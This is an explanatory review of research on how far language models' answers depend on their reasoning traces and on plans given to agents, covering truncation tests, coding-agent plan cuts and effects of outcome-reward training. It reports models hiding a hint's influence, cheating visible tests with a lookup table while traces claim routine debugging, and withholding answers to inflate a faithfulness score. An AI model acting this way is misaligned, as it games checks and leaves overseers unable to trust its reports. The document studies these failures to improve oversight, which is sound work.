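Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared three ways for a model to reason before it answers a multiple-choice question. In the first, the model writes an ordinary trace. The other two are the methods from the example about The Shins and Paramore, where the model answers its subquestions either in a single text or in separate contexts. The researchers call the method with separate contexts factored decomposition.

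Factored decomposition starts with a list of subquestions, some of which may refer to the answers to others. The model first answers the subquestions that make sense on their own. It then rewrites the rest with these answers filled in, and repeats both steps until it signals that it has enough information to answer the original question.

The researchers used an early Anthropic assistant with the same base model as Claude 1.3 and gave it 300 questions from each of four sets: HotpotQA, StrategyQA, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA. The first two require combining several facts and had only yes-or-no answers in this study. The researchers ran the truncation test, known as early answering, on the finished text. They also planted a mistake in one step, had the model rewrite the steps after it, and counted how often the answer changed.

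| Method | AOC (0–100) | Answers changed by a planted mistake | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 10.8 | 9.6% | 86.0% |
| Subquestions in one context | 11.7 | 28.7% | 85.6% |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 20.5 | 33.6% | 81.8% |

Guessing keeps AOC scores low, which is why even the highest may look small. On a yes-or-no question with two subquestions, a model that guessed whenever a step was missing would score only 37.5.

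Answering subquestions in separate contexts could make the final answer depend more on the subanswers. When everything is in one context, the model can see the original question while it answers the subquestions. It may already favor an option and write subanswers that support it, in which case deleting them changes little. In a separate context, the model can't see the original question, so its subanswer is more likely to contain something that the final step needs.

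Another experiment in the paper fits this explanation. The researchers added to each question a remark from the user suggesting a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 21.3 points with ordinary reasoning and by 29.1 points with subquestions in one context, but by only 9.2 points with subquestions in separate contexts.

When a model answers subquestions in one context, the two tests of dependence give different results. Compared with ordinary reasoning, cutting the text had about the same effect, but planting a mistake changed the answer three times as often. A model that loses the line about Paramore can still recall the date. If the line gives a false date, the model may use it, even though it could have answered correctly without the line. Truncation alone would not have shown most of the difference between this method and ordinary reasoning.

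### Does lower accuracy explain the difference?

Factored decomposition was 4.2 points less accurate than ordinary reasoning, and lower accuracy can make answers change more often, as it did in the comparisons of model size. Radhakrishnan and colleagues describe how separate contexts cause errors. The model sometimes wrote a subquestion that made no sense without the original question, failed to get an answer, and asked it again. Sometimes the subanswers supported more than one option.

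Bad subanswers can lead the model away from a correct answer it would have given without them. The truncation test rightly counts this as dependence, but an overseer would not want it. Suppose factored decomposition differed from ordinary reasoning only in making 4.2 more correct answers wrong per hundred questions. Even if each of those answers stayed correct until the last step, they would add at most about four points to the AOC, less than half of the 9.7-point gap. The contribution could be larger, because a net loss of 4.2 could come from making ten correct answers wrong and correcting about six wrong ones.

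The results for individual tasks don't suggest that accuracy is the main cause. Accuracy fell most on OpenBookQA, from 91.0% to 85.7%, yet truncation mattered least on that task for every method. A better check would compare the methods only on questions that both answered correctly.

The layout of the final prompt may also explain some of the higher dependence. In factored decomposition, the subquestions and answers appeared in the user's message, whereas with the other methods they were part of the model's own reply. Models may give more weight to information from a user.

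The initial list of subquestions in factored decomposition is a plan that a person could read and approve. But the researchers shortened the finished text, which also contained the answers, so their result applies more to reasoning traces than to bare plans. They did not try deleting subquestions from the list and having the model continue with the rest.

### Cutting a coding agent's plan

Liu and colleagues did change bare plans. Their coding agent, SWE-agent, comes with the four-step plan described earlier: navigation (finding the faulty code), reproduction, patching and validation. The plan is the same for every bug and contains no facts about any particular one.

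In most of the study's 21,120 runs, four models were each given 500 bugs under eight versions of the plan. Two of the versions can serve as truncation tests, although the researchers did not design the study for that purpose. One removes the whole plan, which is a cut at 0%, and the other removes validation, the last of the four steps. A third version removes reproduction, a step in the middle, which isn't truncation but does show how agents respond to an incomplete plan.

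The table gives each model's success rate with the full plan and describes how the two cuts affected it.

| Model | Full plan | First three steps only | No plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56.3% | Large loss | Minor loss |
| Devstral-small | 64.8% | Smaller loss than without reproduction | Minor loss |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.4% | Slight loss | Substantial loss |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4% | Very large loss, with most runs ending early | Largest loss of the four |

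DeepSeek-V3 behaved roughly as one would expect if each added step helped, but GPT-5 mini performed worse with three steps than with none. Its truncation curve would fall before it rose, and someone who compared only the full plan with no plan would conclude that the plan hardly mattered.

The study did not test cuts after one or two steps. Liu and colleagues left navigation and patching in place because agents almost always do both. That makes sense for their purpose, but it leaves out an informative case. An agent whose plan ends at navigation must either follow the task description and fix the bug, or follow the plan and stop once it has found the faulty code.

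### Steps that agents carry out anyway

Without a plan, agents kept more or less of the standard sequence depending on the model. Devstral-small still tended to navigate, reproduce, patch and validate in that order, with some other work in between. GPT-5 mini followed much of the same sequence but often skipped reproduction, while the DeepSeek models usually just navigated and patched.

For the reduced plans, a score called plan phase fidelity roughly indicates how often agents did the deleted step anyway. It is the number of steps in the plan divided by that number plus the number of other kinds of work the agent did. If an agent has a four-step plan and also runs the project's existing tests, it scores 4/5, or 0.80. If the researchers delete one step and the agent behaves as before, the deleted step counts as extra work and the score falls to 3/5, or 0.60. The ranges below cover the averages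 for solved and unsolved bugs.

| Model | Full plan | Without reproduction | Without validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.80–0.81 | 0.53–0.56 | 0.63–0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.82 | 0.75–0.76 | 0.68–0.69 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.99 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.84–0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.86–0.87 | 0.95–0.98 | 1.00 |

Devstral-small's scores are close to what unchanged behaviour would produce, so it probably kept doing the deleted step in most runs. Liu and colleagues make the same claim about GPT-5 mini and the reproduction step, but the model's score is weak evidence for it. If GPT-5 mini had dropped reproduction completely, its score would still have fallen from 0.82 to about 0.77 because the plan was shorter.

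DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the full plan. When the researchers removed validation from the plan, its average score fell to between 0.84 and 0.87. A run with one kind of work outside the plan scores 0.75, so about half to two thirds of its runs must have included such work, almost certainly validation.

The agent often validated its patch whether or not the plan included that step, which may be why the cut after step three hardly affected DeepSeek-V3's success. The success rate alone doesn't show whether the agent did the missing step anyway or never needed it.

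### Close compliance can go with low dependence

Devstral-small followed the standard plan more closely than any other model. On the study's overall compliance score, which runs from 0 to 1 and also accounts for skipped steps and step order, it averaged 0.90 for unsolved bugs and 0.92 for solved ones. Yet its performance dropped little when the plan was removed. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.72 and 0.76, and its performance dropped the most.

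Liu and colleagues describe both DeepSeek models as complying less with the plan while losing more without it. Their figures for DeepSeek-R1 match this description, but DeepSeek-V3 complied more closely than GPT-5 mini (0.81 to 0.83, against 0.75 to 0.77). Only Devstral-small complied more closely than DeepSeek-V3.

Training may explain the pattern. Devstral-small seems to have learned the whole workflow, while the DeepSeek models seem to have learned a shorter routine. Without the plan, the DeepSeek models tended to write a patch and finish, but they did at least some of the testing when they had it.

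### When part of a plan is worse than none

GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small provide the clearest evidence that a poor plan can be worse than none. Their success rates fell slightly without a plan, but noticeably when the plan left out only reproduction.

The likely reason is that a model treats a shortened plan as complete. With no plan, it uses whatever workflow it learned in training. If the plan says only to navigate, patch and validate, the model may infer that the user doesn't want a reproduction test. The runs support this reading, because both models wrote reproduction tests more consistently with no plan than with a plan that omitted them.

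A plan cut from the end can also act as an instruction to stop. If the last listed step is to patch the code, an agent may submit as soon as it has a patch. This would explain GPT-5 mini's large loss without validation. The model normally uses validation to catch and improve bad patches, and without it, the model tended to submit too early.

The drop in performance after a cut therefore has two possible sources, the missing steps and the agent's false impression that the plan is complete. An experimenter could separate them by running each shortened plan twice, once unchanged and once with a note that later steps are missing. If the note restores most of the lost performance, the agent could manage without the missing steps and had mainly stopped too early because the plan looked complete.

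Agents can't be relied on to notice that part of a plan is missing. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) removed, added or falsified information in tasks for ten recent models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5. In one task, about a company acquisition, the agent inherited a rough plan from which the researchers had deleted a figure needed to value the buyer. The agent could no longer calculate the answer without asking the user for that figure.

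Xu and colleagues then read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed after such a change but had succeeded on the original task. The model rarely questioned the altered material and often carried errors forward without checking. The researchers selected only failures, and the changes included false and irrelevant information as well as deletions, so these runs don't show how often agents overlook a missing step. They do suggest that experimenters should not expect an agent to ask about the missing part of its plan.

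### Failed tool calls and repeated runs

DeepSeek-R1's results with altered plans are weak evidence about the steps themselves. SWE-agent runs only commands written in a fixed format. After the researchers removed the reproduction step from the plan, DeepSeek-R1 wrote commands as ordinary text in 349 cases, which caused repeated errors and eventually ended the run. The same problem ended most of its runs when they removed the validation step.

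Deleting a step probably didn't cause the failures. When Liu and colleagues kept all four steps and added a fifth, a summary of the changes before submission, they found 413 such cases. A closing summary shouldn't make a bug harder to fix, so DeepSeek-R1 may have been sensitive to almost any change in the standard prompt. In a truncation test, that sensitivity would look like dependence on the plan. Running the test with a reworded but complete plan would reveal it.

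Randomness affected every model's results. To measure this, the researchers ran the standard plan three times and counted the bugs for which all three runs succeeded or all three failed.

| Model | Bugs with the same outcome three times, out of 500 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 401 | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 323 | 65% |
| Devstral-small | 308 | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 287 | 57% |

Between a fifth and two fifths of outcomes changed even though the plan stayed the same. GPT-5 mini fixed 34 bugs only when it had no plan, but just four of these remained after the researchers excluded bugs with unstable outcomes.

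They repeated the comparison of plans on the stable bugs and reached the same broad conclusions. But this filter can't remove all the randomness. An agent that fixes a bug 80% of the time will succeed in three runs in a row about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), so the bug will often count as stable even though the agent will fail on it in about one of every five later runs.

The results without validation show signs of this. With the shortened plan, Devstral-small fixed 19 stable bugs that it had failed to fix with the full one, and GPT-5 mini fixed seven. When Liu and colleagues examined such cases, they found that the agents had validated their patches anyway, so the shorter plan probably did not cause the additional fixes.

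### Removing a plan once work has begun

The effect of deleting a plan may also depend on when it is deleted. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) studied agents in ALFWorld, a text-based game about household tasks such as heating food and putting it away. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan before its second action. The researchers then replayed its actions and the game's responses in two versions, one that included the request for a plan and the agent's reply, and one that omitted both. Omitting them amounts to a cut at 0%, with the rest of the history unchanged.

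They compared the model's internal activations just before each action. On their measure, 0 means the activations point in the same direction, and larger values mean they differ more. For Llama-3.1-70B on 80 tasks, the difference fell from 0.453 before the first action after the plan to 0.110 before the next. A smaller Llama model showed a similar fall.

By the second action, the plan may already have shaped the rest of the history. If the plan led the agent to walk to the fridge, both versions of the replay include that walk and what the agent found there. They also include the reasoning the agent wrote before the action, which may repeat parts of the plan. The fall therefore suggests that deleting a plan partway through a job will have a smaller effect than withholding it from the start, but it doesn't show that the model had stopped using its plan.

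The pattern may not hold for other models. In 15 tasks with Qwen3-32B, which reasons before each action, the difference grew over time. The two versions also differed in length, and that alone can alter a model's activations. Mehta and Datta say that isolating the effect of the plan's content would require further controls, such as filler of the same length and plans with steps shuffled or parts removed.

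A separate test measured the effect of deleting old messages, which many agent systems do to save space on long jobs. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model completed 56.7% of its runs with the full history and 22.0% with only its basic instructions and the four most recent messages. When the plan was added back to the shortened history, it completed 20.7%. Without a record of what it had already seen and done, the agent apparently got no benefit from the plan, so a truncation test on a plan should leave the rest of the history intact.

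### Erasing a robot's targets

The robot-arm experiment by Xie and colleagues erased the target positions in a plan instead of cutting off its end. The researchers define the plan's utility as

*U* = success rate with the intact plan − success rate with the targets erased.

They also compared the erasure's effect on the arm's movements with the variation caused by the executor's own randomness, and measured how strongly the executor responded to a different camera image. The table compares three versions of the system on the same 500 simulated starting positions.

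| How the executor receives the target | Success with intact plan | *U* (points) | Change in movement when target erased | Response to camera, relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 91.0% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 100% |
| Direct connection, no limits | 15% | 14 | 348% | 27% |
| Direct connection, with limits | 96.2% | 7.4 | 42.6% | 82% |

The design that scored best on *U* failed 85% of the time. Its executor depended heavily on the plan because it had learned a shortcut. In the training demonstrations, the distance to the target was almost exactly the sum of the movements the executor had to produce, so it could divide up that distance and pay little attention to the camera. On real attempts it couldn't correct its course, and every failure was a timeout.

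The other connected design avoided the shortcut because the researchers added noise to the targets in training, sometimes hid them, and limited when the targets could influence a movement. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend reading *U* together with the success rate and the response to the camera. The same applies to language models, because a large AOC could come from an executor that follows its plan sensibly or from one that makes obvious mistakes by following it.

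*U* also depends on how much success there is to lose. The failing design could lose at most 15 points and lost 14, while the best design lost only about a thirteenth of its success. The erased target matched the arm's current position, so an executor that followed it would stay where it was. Some of the loss may have come from this misleading command, much as a coding agent may stop early when its plan is cut short. The researchers trained each version only once, so the figures could change with another training run.

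### Plans that people have approved

Most research on whether agents follow plans grades what the agents did without changing the plan. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a language model reads the full record of a run, finds the plan, and looks for steps that the agent skipped, reordered or failed to finish. One example is an agent that gives its final answer before completing the investigation it had planned. Oota and colleagues grade runs in much the same way. Neither method can show what the agent would have done with a shorter plan.

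There appears to be no published study in which researchers cut human-approved plans at every step and have an executor finish the task from each shortened version. Radhakrishnan and colleagues cut text at every step, but the model had written that text itself, and the text included the answers. The plan in the coding study was a general workflow that came with the software, and the robot's plans came from another part of the same system.

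This gap matters because an approved plan often specifies details that a general workflow leaves open, such as which library to use or whether to leave the customer database alone. Agents may therefore depend more on approved plans than the coding results suggest, at least for such steps.

The test would take a manageable amount of computing. With four-step plans, 500 tasks and three runs at each of the five cuts, it would need 7,500 runs per model, and Liu and colleagues carried out almost three times that many. Finding people to read and approve 500 plans would probably be harder.

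## Does training change how much the answer depends on the text?

Training can increase or decrease how much a model's answer depends on its reasoning trace. When researchers rewarded a small model only for correct final answers, its answers became less dependent on the trace on about half of 40 tasks but more dependent on a set of hard mathematics problems. Truncation can detect such changes if experimenters run the same test before and after training, but few have done so. All the studies below altered reasoning traces, and none shortened a plan.

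### Two ways to earn the same reward

In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a program compares the final answer with a known one. For a question *q*, the model's chance of giving the right answer *a* is

*p*(*a* | *q*) = Σ *p*(*r* | *q*) × *p*(*a* | *q*, *r*), summed over every trace *r* it might write.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, use this expression for the expected reward. Training can increase the reward in two ways. The model can write useful traces more often, which raises the first factor and leaves the answer dependent on the text. Or it can become more likely to answer correctly whatever the trace contains, which raises the second factor and makes the answer depend less on the text.

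Which of these is easier should depend on the task. The trace becomes optional if a model can learn to do the task without writing anything down. But if the task takes too many steps for that, the model has to learn to write real intermediate results in the trace and use them to get the reward.

### Forty tasks before and after training

In the most direct test, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, separately on 40 tasks such as small Sudoku puzzles, geometry and matrix manipulation (*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*). Each run used 20,000 examples and rewarded only the final answer.

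They cut each trace after every token and measured the probability of the answer the model had given with the whole trace. Their score, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), is

CIR = (1/*T*) Σ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*),

where *p*ₖ is the answer's probability after the first *k* of *T* tokens, *p* is its probability after the whole trace, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. A CIR of zero means that no cut changed the probability.

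CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and 18 ended below 0.1. In one extreme case, a Llama model of similar size trained on a number puzzle ended up with a trace that consisted only of "reasoning process here", a placeholder it had copied from its instructions.

Yu and colleagues then trained the same model on the same tasks to answer immediately, with no trace. They also used a second score, which measured whether another model could work out the answer from the trace alone. On tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, the model that wrote traces was on average 5 points less accurate than the one that didn't, but on the other tasks it was 18 points more accurate. So where dependence was low, the model had mostly learned to do the task without the trace.

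On the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, the same reward had the opposite effect. CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. But across the 40 tasks, gains in accuracy hardly predicted changes in CIR (rank correlation 0.17).

The traces a model writes at the start of this training also affect its final CIR. For eight tasks where CIR had ended near zero, the researchers first trained the model to imitate traces by OpenAI's o3-mini, without showing it the answers, and then applied the same reward. With 64 example traces, CIR ended at about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without them, and accuracy was also higher. Rewarding results seems to strengthen whichever way of reaching the answer already works.

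The models were small, and each run covered a single type of puzzle. Training on twenty thousand similar examples gives a model plenty of chances to learn a shortcut, and broader training may give it fewer.

### A truncation check in a study of language drift

Sullivan and Koller wanted to know why reinforcement learning can make traces hard to read. They used three small models with no previous assistant training, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained each model on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, separately by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards and by supervised fine-tuning (imitating worked solutions). They repeated each combination of model and method with five random seeds, for 30 runs in all.

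The supervised Llama and Gemma models scored higher than the reinforcement-learning versions, so the researchers also tested the checkpoint from each supervised run whose score was closest to the corresponding reinforcement-learning model's. For Qwen, the reinforcement-learning model scored higher, so they matched a checkpoint from its run to the supervised model's score.

To check that the models used their traces, the researchers cut each trace at every tenth of its length, including 0%, and compared the final answer's probability with that after the full trace. The probability rose towards the end of the trace for nearly all models and seeds under both kinds of training, with the exception of Gemma's score-matched supervised checkpoints. The researchers also replaced traces with ones of similar length from other questions. The answer's probability fell by only 0.05 for one of those Gemma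 checkpoints, but by about 0.9 in most of the Qwen reinforcement-learning runs.

These models therefore used their traces after reinforcement learning. But the researchers did not run the check on the untrained models, so the results can't show whether training made the answers more or less dependent on the traces. GSM8K solutions usually end with the calculation that produces the answer, so part of the late rise may come from copying.

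The main experiment shows that an answer can depend on text that is harder for other models to follow. Three other models tried to guess the final answer from part of a trace, without seeing the question. They did worse on Llama and Gemma traces after reinforcement learning than after supervised training, though not on Qwen traces. In one problem, a dog groomer charges $100 and offers a 30% discount. The Llama model called the $100 the total cost of the dog, applied the discount and correctly answered $70. An overseer could not detect this kind of misdescription from a high truncation score.

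### Comparing models from the same laboratory

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared 16 finished models. They deleted one sentence of a model's written reasoning at a time, kept the rest, and asked for the answer again. The table shows how often the answer changed.

| Laboratory | Model | Film-review sentiment | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3.2 | 10.8% | 3.6% |
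| DeepSeek | R1-32B | 39.8% | 91.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| OpenAI | o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |
| xAI | Grok-4, non-reasoning | 7.2% | 6.5% |
| xAI | Grok-4, reasoning | 1.4% | 15.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty argue that the answer's dependence on the text comes from reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning, and that model size matters less. Individual steps mattered much more in R1-32B than in V3.2, which is far larger at 685 billion parameters.

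Their test measures single-step necessity, which can be low when a trace repeats its results, even if truncating the trace would change the answer. A low score in the table therefore doesn't mean the model could have answered without its trace.

The comparisons also don't isolate the effect of training. R1-32B is one of the Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so it differs from V3.2 in origin and size, and it was trained on the outputs of a reinforcement-learned model rather than through reinforcement learning itself. Basu and Chakraborty put Grok-4's reasoning mode among the models without such training because of how it behaved. But xAI said when it launched Grok 4 in July 2025 that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning, so Grok-4's low scores may count against their explanation. Limited ability may also affect the scores, since six small open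 models averaged 55% on mathematics, well above GPT-5.4 and V3.2.

The o4-mini figures look unreliable. When the researchers showed o4-mini a film review with a single sentence of the model's own reasoning, it repeated its original verdict only 1.6% of the time. With two possible verdicts, guessing would match the original about half the time. Perhaps many replies contained no readable answer, which would also inflate the figures in the table.

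Other evidence suggests the opposite. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) started the traces of 12 open models with a flawed argument for a different answer. Comparing models within the same family, they found that adding reinforcement learning after supervised training can reduce faithfulness even when accuracy does not fall. Basu and Chakraborty cite this result as a fall of 10 to 14 points. But RFEval also counts a model as unfaithful if its reasoning and answer disagree, or if it abandons the flawed argument without saying what was wrong. Most failures were inconsistencies of this kind, so a lower score does not necessarily mean that answers depended less on the text.

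### LIFT: training on steps that matter

In LIFT, Swaroop and colleagues tried to increase dependence deliberately, using their step-replacement test to choose training examples. They kept the continuations where the log-probability of the original answer fell moderately. A small fall suggested that the model had ignored the irrelevant fact, and a very large one usually meant that the continuation was gibberish. They then trained the model on the continuations they kept, weighting larger falls more heavily, and added correct answers to protect accuracy.

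Training never used truncated traces, so truncation could be a separate check. The table compares LIFT with versions of the same models that learned only from final answers. The truncation score is the average fall in the answer's log-probability after the trace is truncated.

| Model | Problems | Truncation score, answers only | Truncation score, LIFT | Accuracy, answers only | Accuracy, LIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
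| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 3.95 | 5.32 | 50% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | SVAMP | 2.91 | 4.55 | 70% | 69% |
| Mistral-7B | StrategyQA | 0.21 | 0.64 | 77% | 84% |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 3.47 | 4.66 | 90% | 87% |
| Qwen3-8B | SVAMP | 1.93 | 3.95 | 97% | 95% |
| Qwen3-8B | StrategyQA | 0.15 | 0.35 | 87% | 91% |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 2.54 | 3.87 | 90% | 90% |
| Qwen3-4B | SVAMP | 1.54 | 3.16 | 93% | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B | StrategyQA | 0.15 | 0.48 | 87% | 86% |

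The truncation score rose in all nine cases. The largest proportional gains were on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, but dependence there stayed low. For Qwen3-4B, a typical cut made the answer about 1.6 times less likely after LIFT, compared with 1.2 times before.

Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy. That doesn't seem to hold for Mistral-7B on GSM8K, where accuracy fell nine points, more than the published margins of error can explain. Accuracy fell much further when they gave the correct answers no weight in training. Qwen3-8B's score on the step-replacement test rose to 3.14 on GSM8K, from 1.33 with standard LIFT, but its accuracy was 39% instead of 87%.

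The researchers did not report how accurate the LIFT models were without a trace. Without that baseline, a higher truncation score could mean that a model makes better use of its trace or that it has become worse at answering without one.

### Keeping information in the trace

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) examine how the answer gets its information. If a trace *r* is faithful, everything that matters in the prompt *q* reaches the answer *a* through it. They set out three conditions for faithfulness.

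| Property | Condition | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | H(*a* given *r*) is low: the trace leaves little uncertainty about the answer | The trace is too vague to determine an answer |
| Completeness | I(*q*; *a* given *r*) is near zero: once we know the trace, the prompt adds little information about the answer | A hint in the prompt changes the answer but never appears in the trace |
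| Necessity | Changing *r* changes *a* | The model had settled on the answer before it wrote the trace |

Truncation tests only the third condition. An answer may depend on every line of the trace and also on something that isn't in it.

Jia and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's supposed guess, which was right 75% of the time. As training went on, the model followed wrong guesses more often but seldom mentioned them in its traces. Its accuracy levelled off near 75%, the score it would get by always giving the professor's guess.

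The researchers then tried four changes to how the model learns from each attempt, leaving the rewards alone. One blocked the direct connection from prompt to answer during the calculation of the update, and another stopped the update from strengthening that connection. A third, FACT, disturbed the model's internal representation of the prompt. The fourth, CoT Gradient, let only the tokens in the trace contribute directly to the update. All four made the model mention the guess much more often, and CoT Gradient also made it more accurate when the guess was wrong.

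In a second task, Gemma models with 4 and 12 billion parameters had to repair faulty programs and earned a reward for passing tests they could see. They learned to cheat by storing the expected outputs in a lookup table. Almost all of the smaller model's programs passed the visible tests, but only about 32% passed the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the traces described a routine search for bugs. With three of the four methods, the models still cheated, but the lookup table often appeared in the trace, where a reader could see it.

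In a third experiment, training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with CoT Gradient did not reduce its accuracy on ordinary mathematics problems. The model still followed wrong hints about as often as after standard training, but its traces revealed the hints' influence more reliably. The two methods that weaken the direct connection needed too much memory for this experiment.

A further result is a reason not to rely on the no-text baseline alone. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89% of its traces, and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did so in 54%. Yet removing the trace changed the answer probabilities less for Qwen3-8B than for the distilled model. Both results can be right, because acknowledging a hint is different from depending on a trace, but they would lead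 an overseer to trust different models.

### Training on the truncation score

If the reward includes a truncation score, a model can raise that score by not stating its answer until the last step. The table gives invented match rates for a model before and after such training, on five-option questions with four-step traces.

| Text kept | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 20% |
| 25% | 55% | 20% |
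| 50% | 70% | 20% |
| 75% | 85% | 20% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AOC | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The AOC more than doubles, but this does not necessarily mean that the second model follows its steps any better. The model may pick a letter at random whenever the text is cut before the final line, which names the answer. It could also get the same score by writing three sentences of filler and putting all the reasoning in the fourth. Training could produce this behaviour without any intention to deceive, because it reinforces whichever traces score well. Steady progress lowers the score, since each helpful early step raises the match rate sooner.

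When Yu and colleagues added CIR to the reward, CIR rose and final accuracy stayed about the same, although the model learned more slowly at first. Other models also became better at working out the answer from the trace alone, and the traces contained more explicit calculations, which suggests that the model was not just withholding its answer. For their other score, the researchers checked that the model had not raised it by repeating the question in the trace. They describe no similar check for whether the model raised CIR by giving its answer later in the trace.

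Basu and Chakraborty propose rewarding a model whenever deleting a random step changes its answer. A model could earn that reward by learning to make a mistake whenever a sentence is missing. Their small trial did not measure how necessary the steps were after training. Rewarding consistent reasoning can also fail. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), models that handle images and text were rewarded only when the answer was right and the trace supported it, but training collapsed and the models relied on shortcuts.

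Other tests should be able to detect withholding. If accuracy without text is lower after training than before, the model may be failing to give answers it could previously reach. It is also suspicious if another model can work out the answer from half the trace but the model that wrote the trace can't. If an error planted in an early step never affects the final answer, the early steps are probably filler.

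### The comparison an overseer would want

An overseer needs results from the same model on the same questions before and after outcome training, with the no-text baseline reported both times. The invented figures below show why the baseline matters.

| Model | Correct without text | Correct with full text |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 60% |
| After, if it learned to use the text | 30% | 85% |
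| After, if it learned to answer without the text | 80% | 85% |
| After, if it learned to withhold answers | 10% | 60% |

The second and third rows have the same final accuracy, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them. In the last row, the text appears to add 50 points instead of 30, although the model has not improved.

Training also changes the traces. To tell whether the model relies more on the text or just writes better traces, the versions from before and after training should both answer from the same set of traces as well as from their own. Approved plans make this easier because the experimenter can give both versions of the executor identical plans, cut at the same steps. The tasks should be new to both versions, in case the executor has memorised solutions.

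The executor needs to be run several times with the full plan at each stage, because training may make its behaviour more uniform. Suppose two full-plan runs match 70% of the time before training and 90% afterwards, while half-plan runs match the full-plan result 60% of the time before training and 80% afterwards. The half-plan figure rises by 20 points, but it is 10 points below the full-plan figure both times, so there is no clear sign that dependence on the plan has changed.

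The experimenter should also check individual steps before and after training. In the earlier coding example, the executor wrote a reproduction test in 90% of runs when the plan included that step and in 20% when it didn't. If the 90% falls to 25% after training while the success rate rises, the executor has learned from the reward to skip a step the reviewer approved.

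## What does a flat truncation curve show?

A flat truncation curve shows that the executor did not need the deleted text to reach the same answer, on the questions tested and with the experimenter's method of getting an answer. The executor may still have used the text when it was there, just as a cook who knows a recipe by heart may still read the card. Nearly all the evidence below comes from reasoning traces, but the same limits apply when the shortened text is an approved plan.

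The way an experimenter gets an answer without the trace can change the result. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small open models on yes-or-no questions. On logic puzzles, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was right 83.2% of the time after reasoning and 72.4% of the time when prompted for the answer alone, so at least 13% of its correct answers seem to have depended on the trace. But when the researchers replaced the trace with an ellipsis and left the rest of the prompt unchanged, the model kept its answer on all 50 questions they tried. That prompt still contained worked examples with reasoning, which they think made the questions easier to answer without a trace. The ellipsis test alone would have led an experimenter to conclude that this model never needed its reasoning.

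### Six explanations and how to check them

Several kinds of executor can produce a flat curve. The table gives a check for each explanation and the result that would support it.

| Explanation | Check | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| The executor ignores the plan | Change the plan so that it leads to a different answer | The answer stays the same, even on hard questions |
| It follows the plan but could answer alone | Make the same change, and also run it with no plan | The answer follows the changed plan, but also matches with no plan |
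| The first steps settle the answer | Compare no text with the first step alone | Few matches with no text, many after one step |
| It rebuilds the missing steps | Look for those steps in its actions, or delete facts it cannot know | The steps reappear, or matches fall once it cannot supply the facts |
| It favors one answer option | Reorder the options | It picks the same letter with different content |
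| The task is too easy | Use harder questions of the same kind | The curve is no longer flat |

When text is deleted, an executor that ignores its plan and one that follows it without needing it can both fall back on their own knowledge, so deletion cannot tell them apart, but changing the plan's content can. Cox and colleagues made this kind of change to reasoning traces. For each model and task, they took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly and had GPT-5 make small edits to the reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table shows how often the answer changed, with the range across the five models.

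| Task | After removing the trace | After substituting a misleading trace |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Logic puzzles | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Plausibility of sports statements | 10–52% | 16–54% |

One anachronism question describes a man speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. The models seldom needed a trace to answer questions like this, yet a misleading trace changed most of their answers. They were therefore still reading the text, although someone who had only removed it might have concluded that they ignored it. On questions about social behaviour, the misleading trace changed fewer than a fifth of the answers for four of the five models, which may have ignored the text or read it and disagreed. The researchers sampled the answers at random and did not report how many would have changed with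 the original trace, so the smallest rates in the table may be noise.

With an approved plan, the experimenter can avoid that ambiguity by changing a choice that has no right answer. For example, an instruction to store dates as text could be changed to store them as numbers. Both are reasonable, so a coding agent has no reason to reject either, and the experimenter can see from the finished code whether it followed the altered instruction.

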